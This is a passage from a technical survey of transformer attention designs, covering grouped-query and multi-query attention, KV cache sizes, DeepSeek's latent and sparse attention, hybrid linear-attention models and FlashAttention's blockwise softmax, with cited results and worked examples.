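DeepSeek's developers, who had struggled with recurring loss spikes, report that clipping eliminated the outliers and helped stabilize training without hurting performance. Clipping may not help a small model that already trains smoothly. Costello and Hsu (2025), in *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model with ordinary SwiGLU and with OpenAI's version, and ordinary SwiGLU had a slightly lower loss. They then made the constants learnable separately for each layer, and estimate that the model reached the same loss perhaps 20 percent faster. The learned limits were tighter in the lower layers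 than in the upper ones, from about 6 in layer 7 to more than 10 in layer 26.

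## Sharing keys and values: multi-query and grouped-query attention

Multi-query and grouped-query attention make a trained model cheaper to run by shrinking the KV cache, whereas normalization, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU affect how well or how reliably a model trains.

### The size of the KV cache

The KV cache saves the model from running the whole text through the network again for every new token. Without it, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 500,000 passes of one token each instead of 1,000. The cache holds no queries, because the model needs each query only once. The number of query heads therefore has no effect on the size of the cache, which is

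$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times n_{\text{layers}} \times n_{\text{kv}} \times d_k \times s$$

The 2 counts one key and one value, $n_{\text{kv}}$ is the number of key-value heads, $d_k$ is the length of a key and $s$ is the number of bytes per stored number, usually 2. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 64 query heads of size 128. The table shows its cache with three different numbers of key-value heads (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes, and each larger unit is 1,024 times the one before):

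| Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache at 4,096 tokens | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (multi-head) | 2.5 MiB | 10 GiB | about 1 |
| 8 (grouped-query, as released) | 320 KiB | 1.25 GiB | about 8 |
| 1 (multi-query) | 40 KiB | 160 MiB | about 64 |

At 16 bits per number, the model's weights take up about 140 GB, which leaves about 500 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. That is enough for the caches of 46 conversations of 4,096 tokens each if the model has 64 key-value heads, or 372 if it has 8. This ignores everything else the server has to store.

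The last column explains why a smaller cache also saves time. Ordinary multi-head attention performs only about one operation per byte of cache, far below the H100's limit of nearly 300. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, show that if $g$ query heads share each key-value head, a text of $L$ tokens allows

$$\frac{L}{1 + L/g} \approx g$$

operations per byte. The arithmetic stays the same, but the chip loads each key once for $g$ heads. Even 64 operations per byte is well below what the chip can do, so reading the cache still determines how long attention takes, and an eightfold smaller cache cuts that time by up to a factor of eight.

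How much this matters depends on the workload. A chip serving a few short conversations spends most of its time loading weights, while a chip serving many long ones spends most of its time reading their caches. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a multi-head model with over 500 billion parameters that serves 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once. Its cache totals 3 TB, three times the size of the weights, and the chips must read all of it at every generation step.

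### One key-value head for all queries

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own queries but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. For a batch of $b$ texts of $n$ tokens each, in a model of width $d$ with $h$ heads, the number of memory accesses per arithmetic operation during generation is of order

$$\text{multi-head:}\ \ \frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b} \qquad\quad \text{multi-query:}\ \ \frac{1}{d} + \frac{n}{dh} + \frac{1}{b}$$

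The term $1/b$ comes from the weights, and a larger batch reduces it. The term $n/d$ comes from the cache and doesn't depend on the batch size. Sharing the keys and values divides $n/d$ by the number of heads.

Shazeer tested this on a translation model with 211 million parameters and a language model with 192 million, each with eight heads. The tests also included models that shrink the cache by using fewer heads or shorter keys and values. The models in the last five rows of the table all have a cache one eighth the original size. Shazeer widened the feed-forward layers of the smaller-cache models to keep the total number of parameters the same.

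| Attention | Query heads | Key length | Translation, log-perplexity | Translation, BLEU | Language model, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 | 128 | 1.424 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query | 8 | 128 | 1.439 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head | 1 | 128 | 1.518 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| Multi-head | 2 | 64 | 1.480 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Multi-head | 4 | 32 | 1.488 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Multi-head | 8 | 16 | 1.513 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

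Multi-query attention raised the language model's perplexity by 1 percent, while the alternatives raised it by 3 to 4 percent. For a given cache size, sharing keys among many full-length queries therefore works better than shrinking each head.

The decoder's time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a factor of 12. The cache shrank only eightfold, so reading less data cannot fully explain the speedup, and Shazeer does not account for the rest. Training time per token hardly changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds.

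Google used multi-query attention in its 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but the method has two drawbacks besides the small loss of quality. One is unstable training. For *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several T5-Large models from scratch with multi-query attention. All of them had frequent loss spikes and diverged immediately when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs.

The other drawback is that sharing one set of keys and values can lose much or all of its memory saving when a model runs on several chips. Engineers usually divide the heads among the chips, so every chip needs its own copy of the shared keys and values. Pope and colleagues calculated how long a context PaLM could support on 64 chips, processing 128 texts at once with 30 percent of the memory set aside for the cache. A multi-head version could handle 1,320 tokens. The multi-query version, whose heads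 were twice as large, could handle only 660 with a copy on every chip. When they divided the texts among the chips instead of the heads, the limit rose to 43,000 tokens. This requires extra communication between chips, and it only works if there are enough texts to divide.

### Groups of heads

Ainslie and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention as a middle setting, three and a half years after Shazeer's paper. (Markus Rabe developed the same idea independently.) It divides the query heads into groups of $g$ and gives each group its own keys and values. Head $j$ computes

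$$\mathrm{head}_j = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_j K_{\lceil j/g\rceil}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{\lceil j/g\rceil}$$

where $\lceil j/g\rceil$ is $j/g$ rounded up. In Llama 2 70B, $g$ is 8, so heads 1 to 8 use the first set of keys and values, heads 9 to 16 the second, and so on. With $g = 1$ the formula gives multi-head attention, and with all heads in one group it gives multi-query attention.

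Ainslie and colleagues expected the middle setting to suit large models best. Large models usually have more heads, so going down to a single key-value head is a more drastic cut. The cut is also less useful for them, because the cache grows in proportion to the model's width while the weights grow with its square. With eight key-value heads on eight chips, each chip can hold one head along with the queries that use it, so no head has to be copied to other chips.

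### Converting a trained model

A developer who already has a multi-head model doesn't have to start over. Ainslie and colleagues average the key matrices of the heads in each group,

$$\bar W^K = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} W^K_j$$

and do the same with the value matrices. They then continue the original training for 5 percent of its original number of steps, which took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 chips.

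The extra training is necessary because averaging mixes up the attention scores. A head's new score is the average of its query's dot products with all $g$ old keys. In a group of eight, only one of these is the score the head originally learned to use. Smaller groups disturb the scores less. This fits the results, since the grouped model performed reasonably well immediately after conversion, while the multi-query model was not useful until it had trained further. Both improved with 5 percent extra training and gained little more from 10 percent. Averaging the old heads worked better than keeping one of them, and starting with random new heads worked worst.

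The main test used T5 XXL, the largest T5 model, on five summarization datasets, one translation dataset and one question-answering dataset. T5 Large is a smaller model, included for comparison.

| Model | Seconds per example | Average score | TriviaQA (questions) | CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 42.9 |
| T5 XXL, multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 | 81.9 | 43.8 |
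| T5 XXL, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 | 81.6 | 43.5 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 | 81.3 | 43.0 |

With eight groups, the large model ran 5.4 times as fast as before, and its average score fell by 0.1 points. It was still faster than the smaller multi-head model and scored higher. Going from one group to eight added little time, but the time rose faster as the number of groups approached the number of heads, so Ainslie and colleagues chose eight.

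"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" acknowledges some limits. Five of its seven scores measure word overlap with reference summaries, which is a flawed measure of quality. The paper tests only encoder-decoder models and does not include a grouped XXL model trained from scratch. The converted models had also received 5 percent more training than the multi-head original, which may have hidden part of the quality lost in conversion.

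### Meta's tests for Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, filled part of this gap by training decoder-only models from scratch. They compared three 30-billion-parameter models, each trained on 150 billion tokens. To keep the total size equal, they widened the feed-forward layers by a factor of 1.3 for grouped-query attention and 1.33 for multi-query. These are the scores on six of the eleven tasks:

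| Task | Multi-head | Grouped-query | Multi-query |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 75.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| ARC, easy (science questions) | 71.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 43.0 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 28.0 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

On these six tasks, multi-head and grouped-query attention have identical averages, and multi-query is about 0.6 points lower. The last three tasks are not very informative because the models had trained too briefly to do well on them. Random guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU.

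The difference in memory was much clearer. On eight 80 GB GPUs, the multi-head model ran out of memory at 128 texts with a context of 2,048 tokens, while the multi-query and grouped-query models did not. Touvron and colleagues copied the multi-query model's single key-value head to all eight GPUs in this test, so its cache was as large as the grouped-query model's and the two ran at nearly the same speed. Multi-query attention thus had slightly lower scores and no advantage in memory or speed, and Meta chose eight key-value heads for its 34- and 70-billion-parameter models.

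The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept multi-head attention, according to Mintlify's *Transformer Architecture*. By the formula above, the 7-billion model, with 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128, needs 512 KiB of cache per token, more than the model ten times its size. Multi-head attention has since become rare even in small models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 138 open-model entries, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 4 use multi-head attention as the main mechanism, and most of the others use latent attention.

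### Training loss and the cost of use

Sharing keys and values cannot by itself let a model compute anything that a multi-head model of the same shape could not, because a grouped-query layer is a multi-head layer in which some heads have identical key and value matrices. Any improvement in loss must come from something else, such as easier training or using the saved parameters to widen the feed-forward layers.

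Measured differences are small and go both ways. Zadouri and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 25 to 50 billion tokens and report these perplexities on held-out text:

| Parameters | Multi-head | Grouped-query (4 key-value heads) | Multi-query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 million | 16.72 | 16.58 | 16.97 |
| 433 million | 12.98 | 12.92 | 13.07 |
| 876 million | 11.50 | 11.34 | 11.41 |
| 1.47 billion | 10.31 | 10.20 | |

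The grouped models did better at every size, but only by 0.4 to 1.4 percent, and at 1.47 billion parameters the average accuracy on seven benchmarks was nearly the same (60.2 against 60.1 percent). Raschka points out that grouped-query attention did worse than multi-head attention in DeepSeek's comparison. So there is no good evidence that this component lowers training loss, and a measure of progress based on training compute would give it a value of about zero.

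Sharing keys and values makes models cheaper to use and allows longer contexts, and both benefits have become more valuable. Ma and Patterson note that reasoning models generate long sequences of intermediate text before they answer, which puts more strain on memory. They also report that the price of the fast memory in these chips, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35 percent from 2023 to 2025.

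Eight key-value heads may be too many for long texts. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) finds this common setting already inefficient at 32,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, a larger model with fewer key-value heads can reach the same loss with less than 10 percent of the memory. The extra parameters make up for the quality lost by sharing, and at that length they take up far less memory than the smaller cache saves.

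## Multi-head latent attention and the attention layers that followed

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024 and kept it in V3. The model compresses each token into one short vector, stores only that vector, and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. The resulting KV cache is usually smaller than with grouped-query attention, yet every head still has its own keys and values.

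### Caching a compressed vector

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide and 128 attention heads of size 128 in each layer. Let $x_t$ be the normalized vector of token $t$ as it enters attention. In the equations of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), written here with row vectors, a matrix $W^D$ compresses $x_t$ into a latent vector $c_t$ of 512 numbers. Each head $j$ then has two matrices that expand the latent vector into a key and a value:

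$$c_t = x_t W^D, \qquad k_{t,j} = c_t W^{UK}_j, \qquad v_{t,j} = c_t W^{UV}_j$$

If the model did exactly this during generation, it would save memory but waste arithmetic. For each new token, it would have to rebuild the keys of every earlier token, which takes about 8.4 million multiplications per earlier token in each layer.

Regrouping the product avoids this. Before scaling, the score between the query of token $t$ and the key of token $s$ is

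$$q_{t,j}\,k_{s,j}^{\top} = q_{t,j}\big(c_s W^{UK}_j\big)^{\top} = \big(q_{t,j}\,W^{UK\top}_j\big)\,c_s^{\top}$$

The last bracket depends only on the new token, so the model can turn each query into a vector of 512 numbers once and compare that vector directly with all the stored latent vectors.

Suppose the latent vector is a single number and a head expands it into a key by multiplying it by (2, 1). A token with latent value 3 has the key (6, 3), and its dot product with the query (1, 4) is 18. Taking the dot product of the query with (2, 1) first gives 6, and 6 times 3 is again 18. For the next cached token, the model only has to multiply 6 by that token's latent value.

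The same regrouping works for the values. If $a_s$ is the attention weight of token $s$, then

$$\sum_s a_s v_{s,j} = \Big(\sum_s a_s c_s\Big) W^{UV}_j$$

so the model averages the latent vectors and expands the result once. The key matrix $W^{UK}_j$ thus merges into the query matrix before it, and $W^{UV}_j$ merges into the output matrix after it.

The software does not have to store the merged matrices. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, point out that storing them saves computation but requires more memory traffic. DeepSeek-V3 also produces its queries from a compressed vector of 1,536 numbers, which saves memory in training but does not affect the cache. The merged matrix for each head would therefore measure 1,536 by 512 and contain three times as many numbers as the two matrices it replaces combined.

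### The separate rotary key

Rotary embeddings prevent this merging, because with them the score becomes

$$q_{t,j}\,R_{s-t}\,W^{UK\top}_j\,c_s^{\top}$$

where the rotation $R_{s-t}$ depends on the distance between the tokens. It stands between the query and the matrix that should merge with it, and it is different for every earlier token. In the example above, a rotation of 90 degrees per position would change the query's number from 6 at distance zero to −7 at distance one and −6 at distance two. The model would need a new converted query for each distance, or it would have to rebuild the keys.

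DeepSeek's solution is to leave the rebuilt keys unrotated and carry position in a small additional key. A further matrix turns $x_t$ directly into a vector $k^R_t$ of 64 numbers, to which the model applies the rotation. All heads share this key, as in multi-query attention, but each has its own rotary query $q^R_{t,j}$. The score is the sum of a content part and a position part:

$$\frac{q_{t,j}\cdot k_{s,j} + q^R_{t,j}\cdot k^R_s}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

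Merging still works for the content part, and the model stores the rotary key already rotated. Each token therefore requires 512 + 64 = 576 stored numbers per layer. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, which has no position encoding, keeps the extra key but does not rotate it.

### Cache size and quality

The table compares four kinds of attention, all with 128 query heads of size 128. The last column gives the number of operations attention performs per byte of cache, for a long cache of 16-bit numbers.

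| Attention | Numbers cached per token and layer | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 32,768 | about 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | about 16 |
| Latent | 576 | about 240 |
| Multi-query | 256 | about 128 |

In DeepSeek-V3, latent attention makes the cache 57 times smaller than it would be with multi-head attention. The cache takes up about 69 KiB per token over all 61 layers, roughly a fifth of the figure for Llama 2 70B with grouped-query attention, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters.

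The merged calculation does about four times as much arithmetic as multi-head attention because it compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128. This adds little time on a GPU whose arithmetic units would otherwise wait for memory. Latent attention performs 240 operations per byte, close to the H100's limit of nearly 300. Geens and Verhelst modeled a single conversation, where the chip must also load the attention weights for just one user, and found that memory still limited latent attention on the commercial chips they considered. But its speed depended much less on cache length than multi-head attention's did.

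DeepSeek reported that V2 had a 93.3 percent smaller KV cache and 5.76 times the maximum generation throughput compared with DeepSeek 67B, an older model with a different design. Both figures therefore include the effects of changes other than latent attention.

The evidence on quality comes from DeepSeek's own ablations. As Raschka summarizes them, latent attention did better than multi-head attention, and grouped-query attention did worse. The gain is surprising because keys and values compressed to 512 numbers should carry less information. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, suspect that the separate rotary key explains it, but note that DeepSeek did not report an ablation of that key. The extra key also lengthens every head's keys and queries from 128 numbers to 192, which may help regardless of rotation. The V3 report describes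 latent attention's performance only as comparable to that of multi-head attention. The evidence that latent attention loses little or no quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves a model.

### DeepSeek sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks each cache entry, but every new token still draws on all earlier ones. DeepSeek changed this in V3.2. A small additional network, the lightning indexer, first gives each earlier token a rough score, and full attention then uses only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The indexer's score for token $s$ is

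$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\max\big(0,\ q^I_{t,h}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the indexer's own heads, $q^I$ and $k^I$ are its queries and keys, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ depend on the current token. All the main attention heads read the same latent vectors, so one selection serves all of them.

For each query, the indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows with the length of the text. The amount is small because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers. The main attention's computation per query stops growing once the text is longer than $k$ tokens. The cache doesn't get smaller, because a token skipped for one query may be among the $k$ best for the next.

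According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was the only architectural change from the previous model, V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek added it by continuing to train that model. So the developers did not have to repeat the original training to test or adopt the change.

### Sliding windows

A simpler way to save memory is to mix global layers with sliding-window layers, which draw only on a fixed number of recent tokens and can discard older keys and values.

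Google increased the share of windowed layers from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Raschka reports that Gemma 2 alternated windowed and global layers one to one, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for each global one, with a window of 1,024 tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, Gemma 2's pattern reduces the cache to about 56 percent of its full size, and Gemma 3's reduces it to about 19 percent. In an ablation, Google found little effect on the model's predictions.

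Other developers had mixed results. Mistral used sliding windows in earlier models but appears to have dropped them in Mistral Small 3.1, according to Raschka. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, notes that very small windows or too few global layers had substantially harmed performance in earlier work. Its remedy is a learned attention sink, a number $z'$ for each head that enters only the denominator of the softmax:

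$$a_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z'} + \sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Ordinary attention weights must sum to one, even if no token in the window is relevant. With a large $z'$, a head can give every token in the window almost no weight. Xiaomi's developers found that models with windows and sinks matched or outperformed models with global attention in every layer. *HySparse* (2026) notes that windows in such models can be as small as 128 tokens.

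### Linear attention layers

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size. Without the softmax, the output of an attention head can be regrouped in much the same way as the latent keys:

$$\sum_{s\le t}\big(q_t k_s^{\top}\big)v_s = q_t S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ summarizes all the keys and values so far, and its size stays the same however long the text becomes. For a head of size 128, it has 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary head caches for 64 tokens.

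The disadvantage is interference. Every new token writes into the same matrix, and older information becomes harder to recover. Early versions such as Lightning Attention multiply the state by a fixed factor below 1 at each step, so that old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet, a later design, also corrects what the state already contains:

$$S_t = D_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t^{\top}\big(v_t - k_t D_t S_{t-1}\big)$$

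$D_t$ fades the old state, and $k_t D_t S_{t-1}$ is the value the faded state returns for the new key. The layer writes only the difference between that value and the new value $v_t$, scaled by $\beta_t$. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t$ is 1, the updated state returns exactly $v_t$ for that key.

In Gated DeltaNet, $D_t$ is a single number for the whole state. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own rate of forgetting, so the state can keep some features while clearing others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

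Developers usually mix such layers with ordinary attention, which can look up any earlier token exactly. jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2025, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 of latent attention.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this design with a model that had latent attention in every layer and was trained the same way. The mixed model did better on all the tasks they tested. It needed up to 75 percent less cache, about as expected with only 7 of 27 layers keeping a cache, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

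### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had tried mixed attention earlier and given it up. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model combined Lightning Attention with full attention, but the next generation, MiniMax-M2, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) gave its reasons in a public article, *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main reason was that the mixed design was clearly worse than full attention at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several pieces of information. This weakness became clear at a larger scale, after the design had looked as good as full attention on four common benchmarks, MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. MiniMax developed a substitute measure for the weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the measure would still predict performance in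 a bigger model. Harder tasks also require much more computation before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear.

Software was a second obstacle. Linear attention should in theory take less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but memory traffic limited many versions even in training. They were also more sensitive than full attention to low-precision numbers, and MiniMax had serious precision problems during the reinforcement learning of an earlier model, M1. Linear attention also needed efficient prefix caching, which lets requests that begin with the same text reuse stored results.

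In a separate test, MiniMax converted a full-attention model to sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes many configurations, some with attention sinks, and continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Performance declined noticeably as texts got longer. MiniMax concluded that the heads that retrieve distant information form early in training, and that later training can hardly move their function to other layers. This would also explain why DeepSeek could convert a finished model to sparse attention, because its heads can still attend to any earlier token the indexer selects.

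These results are evidence against one early form of linear attention and against late conversion to sliding windows, but they do not rule out the newer designs. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, the researcher tscholak (2025) objected to readers who took the article to mean that efficient attention was dead. MiniMax itself had written that it was still working on the problem, and VentureBeat reports that MiniMax's M3 series moves to sparse attention.

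Moonshot published Kimi Linear in the same week as MiniMax's article and later scaled the design up 58-fold for Kimi K3. When K3 was released in July 2026, it trailed only the strongest closed models overall in Moonshot's tests. Moonshot also contributed a prefix cache for Kimi Delta Attention to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. So the problems MiniMax described did not prevent a very large mixed model from working well. But Moonshot has not released a version of K3 with full attention in every layer, so a smaller loss in multi-hop reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

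### The attention layers of 2026

By late 2026, several leading open-weight models combined two or more of these methods. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* gives the layer counts for Qwen3.5, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives those for the other models.

| Model | Attention layers |
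|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full attention layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 layers that select 512 cache entries, 20 that compress 128 tokens into one entry |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 latent attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 DeepSeek sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention mixed with latent and sparse attention |

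The mixed models use similar proportions of each layer type. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined seven models from 2026 and found that the median share of layers with access to the whole text was a quarter. From K3 to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed only what these layers read. In K3 they read the full text, while in K3.1 Pro an indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for them, about 0.2 percent of a million-token context.

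DeepSeek-V4 compresses the cache across tokens as well as within each token. One type of layer merges every few tokens into a single cache entry, then uses an indexer to select which entries to attend to. The other merges 128 tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Each entry is a weighted average with learned weights and serves as both key and value for all heads. Because a query can use only completed blocks of merged tokens, both types of layer also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

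Rotary embeddings normally leave values unrotated, but when one entry serves as both key and value, the rotation would carry each token's absolute position into the output. The layer therefore rotates part of the output back by the current token's position, which leaves only relative distances.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations per generated token and 10 percent of V3.2's cache. Part of the saving comes from storing most of each cache entry in 8 bits instead of 16, which nearly halves the cache.

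V3.2, K3.1 Pro and the new attention layers of V4 are component changes in the sense used so far, because each replaces only the attention sublayer. DeepSeek's developers write that V4 retains the transformer architecture. Zhang and colleagues describe Kimi Linear as a "drop-in replacement" for full attention.

The mixed models are harder to classify. A linear attention layer is recurrent, like an LSTM, although Moonshot's algorithm can process text in chunks. In K3, 69 of 93 layers work this way, so recurrence, which the transformer had displaced, has returned to about three quarters of the network. Someone who compared only GPT-3 and K3 could reasonably say the architecture had been replaced. But developers made the change through separate swaps, and they could test each new layer against the one it replaced.

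Some recent changes also affect the residual stream, which made these swaps easy. DeepSeek-V4 widens it into several parallel streams that mix between sublayers. Each sublayer still receives and returns a vector of the usual width, so developers can still swap sublayers. K3 lets layers draw on the outputs of earlier layers through attention scores. Raschka reports that this improves the loss slightly and adds about 4 percent to the cost of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides its 40 layers into a 20-layer causal encoder and a 20-layer decoder. This changes the layout of the whole network, so "component change" no longer describes it well.

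Even together, K3's many changes produced only a moderate gain. Moonshot estimates that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and this figure includes gains from better data and training methods as well as from the new architecture.

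## FlashAttention: the same attention computed with less memory traffic

FlashAttention saves time by never writing the attention scores to the GPU's main memory. It still computes every score, whereas sparse, windowed and linear attention save time by reading less of the text.

### Slow and fast memory

A GPU has several levels of memory, and the faster ones are smaller. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, list these for NVIDIA's H100, which has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors:

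| Memory | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GiB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Cache shared by the whole chip | 50 MiB | 12 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | 228 KiB per multiprocessor | 31 TB/s in total |
| Registers | 256 KiB per multiprocessor | |

Dao and colleagues designed the first FlashAttention for the older A100, whose main memory delivers 1.5 to 2 TB/s. Each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors has 192 KB of on-chip memory. Together these memories hold about 20 MB and deliver around 19 TB/s. On both chips, on-chip memory is roughly ten times as fast as main memory and thousands of times smaller.

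A GPU program, called a kernel, loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes the result back. Standard attention uses three kernels. The first multiplies queries by keys and writes out the scores. The second reads the scores, applies the softmax and writes out the attention weights. The third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. The scores and the weights each form a table with one number for every pair of tokens, so a table of that size moves to or from main memory four times.

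In GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens and heads of size 64, one head's queries take up 128 KiB as 16-bit numbers, and its table of scores takes up 2 MiB. At 32,768 tokens, the queries would take up 4 MiB and the scores 2 GiB. The softmax does only a few operations on each score, so the chip spends most of that step waiting for data.

Engineers had already merged some neighboring steps, such as masking and the softmax, into one kernel. This helped less in training because the kernel still had to write out the attention weights for the backward pass. Merging all three steps was harder because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole row of scores, and a long row's keys and values do not fit in on-chip memory.

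### A softmax in one pass

In practice, software subtracts the row's largest score $m$ from every score before computing $e^z$, because $e^z$ overflows a 32-bit floating-point number once $z$ reaches about 89. The subtraction leaves the weights unchanged, since it divides both the numerator and the denominator by $e^m$. But it normally means going through the row three times, to find the maximum, the sum and then the weights.

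Milakov and Gimelshein of NVIDIA merged the first two passes in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018). Their method keeps a running maximum and a running sum. When a score exceeds that maximum, the method multiplies the old sum by $e^{m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}}}$, so the sum is what it would have been with the new maximum from the start. They prove by induction that the result is exact. Memory accesses per score fell from four to three, and the softmax ran up to 1.3 times as fast on a V100 GPU. They also noted that merging the softmax with the layer before it would save more memory traffic but be harder.

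Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, applied the same correction to the weighted sum of the values, so attention no longer had to store the full table. They learned afterward that Jang and colleagues had published part of the idea in 2019, which was to divide only at the end. For one head and 16,384 tokens, the extra memory fell from 1 GB to 17 MB, but their version ran about 13 percent slower than standard attention on Google's TPUv3 chip, and about 35 percent slower when it also computed gradients. They suggest that standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory traffic well on a TPU.

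Exact attention without the full table existed before FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues contributed a much faster version for GPUs by planning the whole calculation around the two kinds of memory.

### Block by block

FlashAttention does all of attention in a single kernel. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks of typically 64 or 128 tokens, small enough for on-chip memory. In the order used since version 2, a multiprocessor loads one block of queries and then goes through the blocks of keys and values one after another. For each query it keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and a running output $o$, which start at minus infinity, zero and zero. A new block with scores $z_s$ and values $v_s$ changes them to

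$$m' = \max\big(m,\ \max_s z_s\big), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_s e^{z_s-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_s e^{z_s-m'}\,v_s$$

After the last block, the attention output is $o/\ell$.

Suppose a query has the scores 1, 2, 3 and 0, the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two tokens:

| Step | $m$ | $\ell$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (scores 1 and 2) | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 3.68 + 20 = 23.68 |
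| Multiply the old totals by $e^{2-3}$ | 3 | 0.503 | 8.71 |
| Add block 2 (scores 3 and 0) | 3 | 0.503 + 1 + 0.050 = 1.553 | 8.71 + 30 + 1.99 = 40.70 |

The output is 40.70 divided by 1.553, or 26.2. The ordinary softmax gives the four tokens weights of 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032, and the average of the values under those weights is also 26.2. The chip discards the first block's scores before it works on the second block.

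With causal masking, the kernel can skip every block that lies entirely after the current queries. That is about half of all blocks in a long text, and skipping them makes attention 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention reloads the queries and keys and recomputes each block of scores instead of storing the weights. The forward pass saves $L = m + \ln \ell$ for each query, so the backward pass can compute each weight directly as $e^{z_s - L}$, without another running sum. (Version 1 saved $m$ and $\ell$ separately.) Recomputing results to save memory normally slows training, but here the extra arithmetic takes less time than reading stored weights would.

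FlashAttention also has smaller rounding errors than standard attention. Shah and colleagues compared 16-bit versions of both with a 64-bit reference, using inputs with a few very large entries. FlashAttention's typical error was 1.7 times lower because it keeps intermediate results in 32 bits.

### How much traffic it saves

For a text of $N$ tokens, heads of size $d$ and on-chip memory with room for $M$ numbers, Dao and colleagues prove that the numbers moved to and from main memory grow as

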